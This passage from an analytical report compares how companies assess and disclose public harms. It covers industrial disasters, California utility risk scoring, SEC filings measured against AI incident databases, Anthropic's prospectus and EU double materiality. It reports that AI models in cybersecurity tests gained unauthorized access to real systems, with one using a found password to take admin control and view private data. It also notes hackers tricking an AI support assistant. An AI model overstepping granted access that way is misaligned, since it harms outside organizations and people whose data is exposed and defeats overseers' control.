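The court refused in 2023. It said it could set the settlement aside only for fraud, which the government had not alleged, and noted that 500 million rupees was still available for pending claims. Survivors' groups condemned the ruling. According to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*, one of their leaders said the judges had ignored arguments that Union Carbide used fraud to get the settlement.

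Because the civil case ended before trial, it produced no finding on how Union Carbide had rated the danger beforehand. The Deepwater Horizon inquiries did examine BP's risk register.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. Eleven people died, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that 17 others were injured. Brook (2025) reports in *15 years after Deepwater Horizon oil spill, lawsuits and coastal restoration* that 134 million gallons of oil entered the sea and that the spill killed tens of thousands of seabirds and sea turtles.

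A BP standard from January 2009 warned about poor assessment of risks to health, safety and the environment, and it required every facility to keep a risk register. The Macondo engineers kept theirs in a spreadsheet. A federal panel, whose report was published by the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, found 23 risks in it. The spreadsheet offered eight categories, including health and safety, environmental and reputation, but the engineers had used only cost, production and schedule. They had listed a well control problem, the kind of failure that destroyed the rig, under cost.

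The register had a place for harm to people, but the engineers left it empty. Better labels might not have helped much, because the team did no risk analysis in the register after June 20, 2009, ten months before the explosion.

The panel listed seven later decisions that saved BP money and rig time, and judged that at least five of them increased the risk. One was to use six instead of 21 centralizers, devices that keep a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. An engineer wrote of that choice, "who cares, it's done, end of story, we'll probably be fine." The panel found no statement that anyone had deliberately traded safety for money. It also found no evidence that the cost-cutting decisions had gone through BP's formal risk assessments.

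The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that BP required fairly robust risk analysis while engineers planned a well but left it mostly to the team's discretion once drilling began. Almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout came during drilling. BP's own 2008 review had called for "stronger major hazard awareness" in the Gulf, but its improved procedures weren't in place for the Macondo well.

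Transocean also had a warning. In December 2009, gas entered the pipework of one of its North Sea rigs after the crew had tested a barrier and judged it sound. The crew shut the well in time, but the company lost more than £5 million and 11 days of work. Transocean wrote up the lessons but sent its fullest advisory only to North Sea staff. It posted a shorter one online, but the commission's lawyers found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it. This is a discouraging precedent for proposals that rely on companies learning about large accidents from small ones.

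BP's bill, unlike Union Carbide's, was enormous. In July 2016, BP put its total charge at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax (BP, 2016). The $17.6 billion difference is tax relief, so governments in effect bore more than a quarter of the cost. The 2015 settlement with federal, state and local governments included a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty, according to Fortune's *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims* (2015). Shale Experts, a trade site, lists another $7.1 billion for damage to natural resources, which BP is paying over 15 years. At the end of 2025, BP still owed $7.3 billion for the spill.

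Much of this money did repair damage. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) put the total invested in restoration at $3.34 billion across 384 projects.

People who blamed the oil for their illnesses did much worse. Brook reports that courts dismissed all but a handful of about 4,800 lawsuits over health problems, and that only one of the plaintiffs had won a settlement. A separate settlement in 2012 paid sick workers and residents $67 million, about a tenth of 1% of BP's $65 billion total cost, and nearly 80% of the claimants got no more than $1,300 each. BP denies that the oil made people ill, and if it is right, these payments are little evidence of unpaid harm. But if the oil did make them ill, the accident caused a large harm that BP hardly paid for, because the victims couldn't prove the cause.

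At the time of the Deepwater Horizon accident, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million per spill, excluding cleanup costs. The cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and BP said it would not rely on the cap. An estimate of BP's potential loss based on the cap would have been too low by tens of billions of dollars.

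Transocean tried to use an older limit, from the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. Under the Act, shipowners who didn't know of the negligence owe no more than the value of the ship and its cargo after the accident, so a more destructive accident can leave the owner owing less. The rig had been worth about $650 million before it sank, according to ProgramBusiness' *Transocean Petitioning Court to Limit Liability in Gulf Rig Blast*. UPI's *Transocean seeks relief from Gulf spill* (2010) reports that the company asked a court to limit its liability to $26.7 million.

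The attempt mostly failed against environmental claims. After the Justice Department objected, Transocean said it had not meant to restrict the government's claims under the 1990 act (Claims Journal, 2010). A judge then allowed most suits under environmental laws to proceed, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge Rules Maritime Law Doesn't Shield Transocean from Most Environmental Suits*.

Transocean had better protection in its contract with BP. MarineLink (2014) reported that a federal court in 2014 found BP, but not Transocean, grossly negligent, and upheld BP's promise to cover Transocean's compensatory damages. Transocean, which operated the rig, could therefore pass much of its liability to BP, which had hired it.

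At the Macondo well, BP failed to assess a risk to itself. An explosion could cost the company $65 billion, so even if it cared only about money, it had a strong reason to spend a little more on the well. Limited liability therefore doesn't fully explain the accident. Making companies pay for public harm gives them a reason to look for risks to the public, but they can still miss those risks.

### The Camp Fire

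On November 8, 2018, a fire started under a transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility. It reached the town of Concow within an hour and then spread to Paradise, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). International Business Times' *PG&E Power Lines Caused California's Deadliest Fire, Destroying 14,000 Homes* reports that the fire killed 85 people, destroyed nearly 19,000 buildings and caused $16.5 billion in damage.

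Investigators traced the Camp Fire to a nearly century-old hook that had worn through after decades of swinging in a windy canyon. A summary of the grand jury's investigation, quoted by KPBS, blamed "a corporate culture of elevating profits over safety" and said PG&E had taken shortcuts. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and said it valued public safety above all else.

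The criminal penalty was small. According to One News Page's *Profits over safety*, the maximum fine was $3.5 million, or about $42,000 per manslaughter count, plus $500,000 toward the county's investigation. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence, so no one faced prison, which economists suggest as a deterrent when a company can't pay for the harm it does.

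Civil claims from the Camp Fire and several earlier fires were so large that PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Its reorganization plan set up a trust for the victims, nominally worth $13.5 billion, about half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust could not pay all approved claims in full, so people who had lost homes or relatives bore part of the shortfall.

The shares also gave the victims a financial reason to want the company that had burned down their homes to survive, since the shares' value depended on PG&E's profits. If PG&E's equipment had started another large fire before the trust sold the shares, the share price would probably have fallen and the victims would have had less to divide.

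Work to fix PG&E's risk management is still under way. According to BTW Media, several corrective actions that the state regulator adopted in 2023 aren't due until December 31, 2026.

### Three accidents as evidence

These three accidents are famous because they were so bad, which means they aren't a random sample. They can show that an accident's cost to the company sometimes bears little relation to the number of people killed. But they aren't enough to estimate what share of public harm companies usually pay for, or to conclude that Union Carbide would have paid less than BP if both accidents had happened in the same country.

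Hindsight also weakens the findings about risk assessment. Investigators searched BP's files because the rig had exploded. Other companies may have kept equally careless registers without having an accident, and nobody published those registers. The Macondo spreadsheet shows how a company can leave deaths out of its records, but not how often this happens or whether a better spreadsheet would have saved the rig.

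In all three accidents, victims had a better chance of compensation because most of the dead and injured could be identified, investigators established where the gas, oil or fire had come from, and the courts kept working. Even so, many people received little or nothing. A catastrophe caused by an AI system might meet none of these conditions. The developer would then probably bear a smaller share of the harm, although a government might respond to a disaster on that scale by seizing the company or changing the law.

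### California's rules for scoring risk

California requires its large energy utilities to account for possible harm to the public before an accident happens. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much these companies may charge customers, and therefore which safety projects customers pay for. *California's Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (Battis, 2022), a paper by a CPUC analyst, describes how the regulator made risk assessment the first step in these decisions. Each utility draws up an enterprise risk register, ranks the risks and analyzes what it could do about the largest ones.

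The rules changed soon after the Camp Fire, but not because of it. Utilities and other parties had agreed on them in May 2018, and the CPUC approved them that December. CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) required each utility to build a multi-attribute value function, a formula that combines different kinds of harm into a single score. The formula had to include at least safety, reliability and financial loss, and safety had to carry at least 40% of the weight. In its simplest form, the score for an event is:

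100 × Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ / Mᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the size of one kind of harm, Mᵢ is the top of the utility's scale for it, and wᵢ is its weight. The risk is the score multiplied by the event's yearly probability.

Suppose a utility gives safety a weight of 40%, reliability 20% and financial loss 40%. Its scales stop at 100 deaths, 20 million customer-hours without power and $5 billion. It estimates that a wildfire has a 2% chance of happening each year and would kill 50 people, cause 5 million customer-hours of outages and destroy $1 billion of property. The last column of the table shows the same fire under the method that replaced this one, with each death valued at $10 million and each customer-hour at $20.

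| Harm | Amount | Score, 2018 method | Value, 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 20 | $500 million |
| Outages | 5 million customer-hours | 5 | $100 million |
| Property | $1 billion | 8 | $1 billion |
| Total | | 33 | $1.6 billion |
| Risk per year | | 0.66 | $32 million |

Deaths make up most of the score even if the families never sue. That is a major change from a register that lists only the utility's own losses, but the minimum weight alone doesn't determine how much each death counts. In this example, one death adds 0.4 points, the same as $50 million of property damage. If the utility extended its safety scale from 100 deaths to 1,000 and kept the 40% weight, a death would count the same as only $5 million. If the scale stops at 100 deaths, a fire that kills 10,000 people gets the same safety score as one that kills 100.

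Because utilities designed their own formulas, outsiders couldn't compare the scores. Voice of San Diego quotes CPUC staff likening the process to "adding two rotten apples, seven rotten oranges and two missing dollars." A score of 0.66 also doesn't show whether a project is worth its cost.

In 2022, CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* replaced the scores with standardized dollar values for safety and for electric and gas reliability. Utilities now divide the dollar benefit of a safeguard by its cost. If insulated wires costing $12 million a year would halve the chance of the invented fire, they would prevent $16 million of expected harm, for a ratio of 1.33. Leaving the deaths out of the register would lower the ratio to 0.92, and the wires would no longer be worth buying. If the register counted only what the utility expected to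 pay after the fire, say $600 million, the ratio would be 0.5.

Dollar values have no ceiling either. At $10 million per death, the 100,000 deaths from the contaminated product in the earlier example would add $1 trillion, so the product would no longer tie with the factory fire. The CPUC's method could therefore represent a catastrophe at roughly its full size if the utility could estimate its probability.

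Borden (2023), an energy consultant, says the method's advantages include greater transparency and more consistent calculations, but cautions that some kinds of harm have no readily available dollar value. He also notes that a utility may have to base its assumption about how well a safeguard works on expert opinion. In the example, the wires would fail the test if they cut the chance of fire by a third instead of half.

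In the first dispute over the value of a life, the CPUC told PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric to choose a lower figure, according to Voice of San Diego's *Utilities Value Human Life Too Much, Regulators Believe* (2025). A CPUC spokesperson said an inflated value could make expensive, capital-intensive projects look more cost-efficient than they are. Customers pay for utilities' capital investments plus a return, so burying power lines can increase profits as well as safety. A company that has to pay for its own safeguards has an incentive to understate the harm instead.

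The method has changed what utilities spend. The regulator ordered both companies to bury fewer miles of line than they had planned, even though burial removes nearly all the risk that the equipment will start a fire. According to Energy Central (2025), the regulator also tightened the rules for long-term burial plans in December 2025, limiting them to projects whose benefits at least equal their costs. It is much harder to establish whether the scoring has saved lives, because severe fires are rare and utilities have also changed their equipment and how they operate it.

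## Company filings compared with recorded AI incidents

BP's risk register for the Macondo well became public only because the rig exploded. Most registers stay private, so outsiders can't check whether a company has listed the harm it might do to them. But companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a list of their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Researchers have compared those lists with ten years of incidents in which AI systems caused harm.

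### What US securities law requires

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. The company puts this description under "Risk Factors," first in the prospectus for its initial sale of shares and then in its annual report (Form 10-K). It has to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, but it doesn't have to explain how the risk affects anyone else.

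A risk is financially material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and on its size relative to the whole company.

A risk register uses much the same two estimates and has the same problem with very large harms. Once an accident is big enough to wipe out the shareholders, further harm to the public doesn't make it more material.

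Like a severity band, materiality depends on the size of the company. A $50 million settlement over a discriminatory hiring system could be important to investors in a small software company but trivial to investors in Alphabet, Google's parent.

Companies run a greater legal risk from misleading statements than from omissions. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, investors can't sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main antifraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce Item 105. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after the harm has occurred may be misleading investors. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of its users' data this way. The law is stricter for a prospectus, because people who buy the shares can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required.

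### How the researchers matched incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. To compare the two, they sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities.

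Language models did most of the reading. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every incident and every passage about AI, and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labeled samples of the same material, and a person checked 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If pₒ is the share of labels on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

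κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Opus's kappa with the person was 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on filing passages. The two models agreed closely on an incident's risk type (0.88 to 0.90) but less closely on which company had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with the person is the more convincing check, though it covers only 200 items.

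The researchers then excluded 6,771 incidents because no company that files with the SEC had provided or deployed the system, and another 329 because there was no suitable filing either before or after the incident. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it disclosed it in its next annual or quarterly filing or reported the incident separately.

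| Category | Disclosed before | Disclosed after | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident counts as covered because Alphabet had warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. This incident counts as missed because neither Alphabet filing mentioned that type of risk.

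Even a general statement in a company's filing could count as covering an incident. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering Bing Chat making things up in long conversations. The researchers had two models reread 94 covered incidents alongside the matching passages. Each model judged that the passages described the harm in 89 cases, but almost half of those descriptions were general statements about AI or about another system. Under a stricter comparison, companies would therefore have missed more than half of the incidents.

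### Which harms companies disclosed

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies had disclosed the risk for none of the 65 incidents that harmed the information ecosystem.

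The share of missed incidents also rose with the number of people affected. Companies missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

According to the researchers, companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. A car crash can lead to a recall and lawsuits. Someone whose private data leaks can complain to a regulator or claim compensation. Companies disclosed privacy risks more often than social harms, though for fewer than half of the incidents. Disinformation harms many people slightly and seldom gives any one of them a legal claim. This fits the economic theory of liability, in which companies rarely bear the cost of scattered and untraceable harms.

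Fraud is a useful test of this explanation because a scam that uses AI looks like an obvious business risk. Companies still missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. Many of those missed were cases such as deepfake advertisements on Facebook, where the victims lost the money and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

The researchers saw only what companies disclosed, so they can't rule out that social harms cost companies money that the companies never mentioned. Companies may also have left out some harms because they deny causing them. It is much easier to dispute that a search engine has damaged press freedom than that a car has hit a wall.

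Companies that disclose a risk don't always mention the people it could harm. For 951 incidents, the company disclosed the risk before or after the event. In 525 of them, at least one passage in its filings identified someone other than the company who could suffer. In 365, the passages described harm only to the company, such as fines or lost revenue. Companies were especially likely to leave other people out when they warned about the safety and reliability of their systems. Tesla, by contrast, told investors that it expected its vehicles to be involved in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury."

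### Chance, categories and time

Some companies may match more incidents simply because they list more risks. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times, and compared the results with what the companies had disclosed beforehand.

| | Actual share disclosed beforehand | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
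| All incidents | 45% | 45% |
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

Chance can't explain why companies disclosed so few social harms. It explains much more of their apparent success in disclosing system failures, because the figure from shuffled data is only eight percentage points lower than the real one.

The gap in prior disclosure between system failures and social harms also appears among the thirteen companies that had incidents of both kinds. It was 52 percentage points for these companies, compared with 61 across all incidents, so it doesn't come from comparing companies that disclose a lot with companies that disclose little. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The figures were 61% and 4% at Meta, and 60% and 0% at Microsoft.

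The size of the gap depends heavily on how finely the risks are divided. With 24 risk types, a warning that a chatbot may give false answers doesn't count as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. The researchers repeated the comparison with seven broad categories, and then again counting disclosure of any AI harm as a match.

| Match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
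|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 risk categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Companies missed social harms more often at every level, so the direction of the result is solid. The 2% figure is less certain because it depends on treating false answers from a chatbot and damage to public information as separate risks. Separating them seems right for someone trying to prevent the harm, since the two call for different precautions.

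The share of incidents involving a risk that companies had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because the number of incidents with a disclosed risk rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while the number without one stayed between about 25 and 35 per quarter. For social harms, the undisclosed share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% afterward.

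Companies seldom added to what they had written about a risk after an incident. In 45% of the covered cases, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the text without adding anything about that risk. For example, in April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had already told investors about security weaknesses in its AI, and its next filing revised the warning only in general terms. Companies themselves reported the event in only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

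The databases depend on news coverage, so they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and they record allegations as well as established facts. They also make it hard to study the incidents that most resemble a catastrophic misuse of AI. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all recorded incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match to filings. In nearly half of the malicious cases, the records list no company that provided or deployed the system.

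### What annual reports say about AI

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning." The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

Most of these companies wrote very little about AI risk, and the average in 2024 was 2.7 sentences per company. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Some companies in the first group may have had good reason to worry about other people's use of AI, such as to attack their computers. Others may have added a sentence because other companies had done so.

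The researchers then read 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. Legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or a rival with better AI, came up most often. The researchers also found growing attention to dangers that matter to society, including cyberattacks and fraud. But many statements were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

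Experience with cybersecurity suggests that more disclosure isn't always more informative. Companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, the association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it. When nearly every company gives the same warning, investors can learn almost nothing from it about which companies are dangerous, even if the warning is true.

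### How closely filings follow internal registers

Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company first disclosing a new type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous 12 months. Companies seem to have written more about widely discussed risks than about risks they had encountered with their own systems.

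A filing can therefore leave out a risk that managers track closely. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of the 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users. The company probably has internal records of the injuries, since US employers must log serious ones, but a single injury is too small to affect its share price.

A filing can also contain a warning that no risk manager rated. Lawyers draft the risk factors for readers who may later sue. Item 105 doesn't require a probability, a named owner or a budget for safeguards, which are the parts of a risk register that would show how seriously the company takes the risk. A harm's absence from a filing is good evidence that the company did not consider it worth telling investors about, but much weaker evidence that nobody inside was working on it.

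### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first risk factors on October 26, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects, so the filing is a likely place to find a discussion of public harm.

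Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when they filed to go public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

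Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also says that its best models can already meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete."

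Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic's filing is. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to include such existential warnings in the paperwork for a share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

"Concerns have been raised" is an unusually alarming phrase for a prospectus, but a mild one for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. Nolan (2026) reports that estimate in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A likelihood anywhere near that would put the risk at the top of a risk register.

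Anthropic describes each danger to the public and then explains how it would affect the company. The table gives examples from the passages that Ortutay and Nolan quote or summarize.

| Danger to the public | Effect on the business |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures | Safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business" |
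| Another developer's AI causes a serious incident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" |
| Bad actors use the models to do damage, or safeguards fail to stop them | Harm to the company |
| Data centers use scarce land, water and electricity | New requirements or charges |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Losses that insurers may be unable to cover |

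This is the same translation COSO and WBCSD recommend for a risk register, and it has the same drawback. Nothing in the right-hand column would grow if the catastrophe killed a million people instead of a thousand.

If someone used a competitor's model to help carry out an attack, as in the second row, Anthropic might lose customers and face new rules without having hurt anyone. That gives Anthropic a financial interest in the whole industry's safety, though its rivals also benefit from whatever it spends on safety.

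Anthropic comes closest to admitting how large the harm could be in its warning about insurance. It writes that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise. The company would bear the uninsured losses until it went bankrupt, and the victims would bear the rest.

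Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a worst-case AI disaster could cause. The company has also given some indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

Precautions also appear among the business risks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Nolan reports that the company also warns of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow all lawful government uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Investors need to know about these risks, but anyone who read the section as a list of dangers to avoid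 would be avoiding safeguards as well as disasters.

In one respect, Anthropic disclosed more than the companies in the incident study usually did. Mills reports that the prospectus describes four models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had come across to gain administrator access, changed the system's settings, and accessed one person's private data. Anthropic says there is no evidence that the models were pursuing anything other than their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight.

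OpenAI confidentially submitted its own S-1 to the SEC in June 2026 but had not decided when to go public, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Its risk factors remain unpublished but may eventually provide a comparison.

### Whether the public needs a statement of its own

A prospectus is supposed to inform investors, so a harm that costs them nothing arguably doesn't belong in it. The SEC's job is to protect investors, and it has no special competence to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. A prospectus that tried to cover every effect on society would also be even harder to use than Anthropic's, which has 93 pages of risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies planning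 to go public often disclose a sprawling set of risks.

This reply defends the prospectus well, but it doesn't give people other than investors the information they lack. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, accepts that the document does its job for investors with "unusual zeal." He objects that it doesn't account for the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, or for the possibility that shareholders might one day have to pay for that harm. He wants the company to file a second document, a Public Risk Statement.

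Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, draws on a register of 103 AI risks he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The register ranks risks by severity and records who bore the costs and whether remedies exist. He finds that it includes harms Anthropic's risk factors omit. For example, the company mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Under his proposal, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

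That would be useful to workers and investors, since checking reduces the gains customers are paying for. But some of his other examples show how hard it would be to decide what belongs in one company's statement. A Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly accused people, and Kenyan content moderators did traumatic work, but Anthropic's models did not cause either harm. A register drawn from investigations, court cases and press reports is also a better guide to past harms than to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. And readers would need some way to challenge a misleading statement, as investors can challenge a prospectus.

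Allmendinger and colleagues also support requiring companies to report their effects on people, whatever the financial consequences, as EU law does under double materiality. They add that governments could make more harms financially material by fining companies for them. The largest fines under the EU's AI Act, for prohibited uses of AI, are 7% of worldwide annual revenue, or $3.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. Any investor would want to know about a fine that large, but it is less than a thousandth of a $5 trillion harm. It could therefore lead a company to list a catastrophe among its risk factors without conveying how bad the catastrophe would be.

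US securities law already makes one exception for harm to people. Since 2010, companies that operate mines have had to report safety violations and deaths at their mines in their SEC filings, even when the sums would not matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at US mines fell after companies had to disclose this information. A similar rule for AI companies would cover incidents like the takeover of Instagram accounts far better than general risk factors do, but it would provide no information about a catastrophe until one had occurred.

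## Double materiality in EU sustainability reporting

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires the large companies it covers to report a matter if it passes either of two tests, a rule called double materiality. A matter passes the financial materiality test if it is important to investors. It passes the impact materiality test if the company's effect on people or the environment is significant, regardless of what that effect costs the company. Under US securities law, a company can leave a harm to the public out of its filings if the harm wouldn't matter to investors.

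### How a company applies the two tests

The detailed rules are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the EU revised in 2026. The current text appears in *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026) from EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards.

A company usually starts with its impacts. It looks at its own operations, its suppliers and the use of its products, and lists the good and harm it does or might do. It then rates the severity of each harm by three factors:

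- scale, meaning how serious the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people it affects or how far the damage spreads
- irremediable character, meaning how far anyone could restore the victims or the environment to their earlier state

A harm's scale, its scope, or the difficulty of remedying it can be enough on its own to make the harm severe. If the harm is already happening, its severity alone determines whether it is material. If the harm is only possible, the company also considers its likelihood, but severity takes precedence for possible harm to human rights.

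The company rates its financial risks and opportunities separately, by likelihood and the size of their financial effects, much as it would in a risk register. It cannot subtract benefits from harms, so a drug company cannot use the patients it cures to offset the harm its factory does by poisoning people nearby.

Repairs made during the year don't lower a harm's severity rating either. After an oil spill, for example, a company can count its work to contain the oil, but not its repair of the damage. ERT's *ESRS challenges and improvement proposals* (2026), from a lobby group of large European companies, called the rating method "complicated and not practical" and asked for more credit for measures taken during the year. But if repairs lowered the rating, a company could injure people, make amends and leave the injuries out of its report.

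### A recommender system under both tests

Suppose a video platform has revenue of €20 billion a year and 60 million users in the EU. Its recommender, the AI system that picks the next video, keeps people watching by showing them hostile and often false political videos. The extra viewing brings in €300 million a year in advertising revenue. The platform treats an effect of €200 million a year or more as financially material.

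EU law on digital services lets the Commission fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. The maximum fine for this platform would be €1.2 billion, and the platform estimates a 5% chance of such a fine each year.

| What the platform rates | Its finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Voters believe false claims, and some threaten candidates | Serious |
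| Scope | 60 million users, and everyone else who lives with the election result | Very wide |
| Irremediable character | Nobody can rerun last year's debate | Mostly permanent |
| Likelihood of the harm | Already happening | Not needed |
| Financial risk | Expected fines of €60 million a year | Not material |
| Financial opportunity | €300 million a year | Material |

If the platform applied only the financial test, it would report the recommender as a source of growth. Under the impact test, it must also report the recommender's damage to public debate, even though the platform expects to lose little money from that damage.

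The platform would then have to decide where to report the harm. The ESRS cover ten topics, and none is specifically about AI. The topic on consumers includes users' privacy and access to information, while the one on affected communities includes freedom of expression. Neither clearly covers the harm that damage to an election does to people who never use the platform. When a material impact doesn't fit the listed topics, the company must write its own disclosure.

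The platform also rates itself, so it could argue that its viewers were already angry, and an outside auditor would find that hard to disprove. The ESRS require it to use reasonable information that it can get without undue cost or effort, but not to search exhaustively for evidence of harm. Consultation with affected people is an important input when it happens, but the standards don't require a separate consultation for the report.

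### Investor standards and impact standards

Two other standard-setters each cover one side of the EU rule. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the IFRS Foundation, writes standards for investors on sustainability matters that could affect a company's cash flows or access to capital. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards cover a company's most significant effects on the economy, the environment and people. *Double Materiality in Practice* (Nahrstedt, 2026) describes double materiality as a combination of the two approaches.

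The platform would report the €300 million opportunity under the ISSB's standards but could leave out the damage to public debate. GRI's standards would require it to report the damage whether or not investors cared. The ESRS require both, which makes the report longer and leads to more disputes about what to include.

The investor approach is easier to defend if harm to the public eventually costs the company money. An investor who looks far enough ahead would then want to know about most of the serious harms.

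### Whether public harms become financial in time

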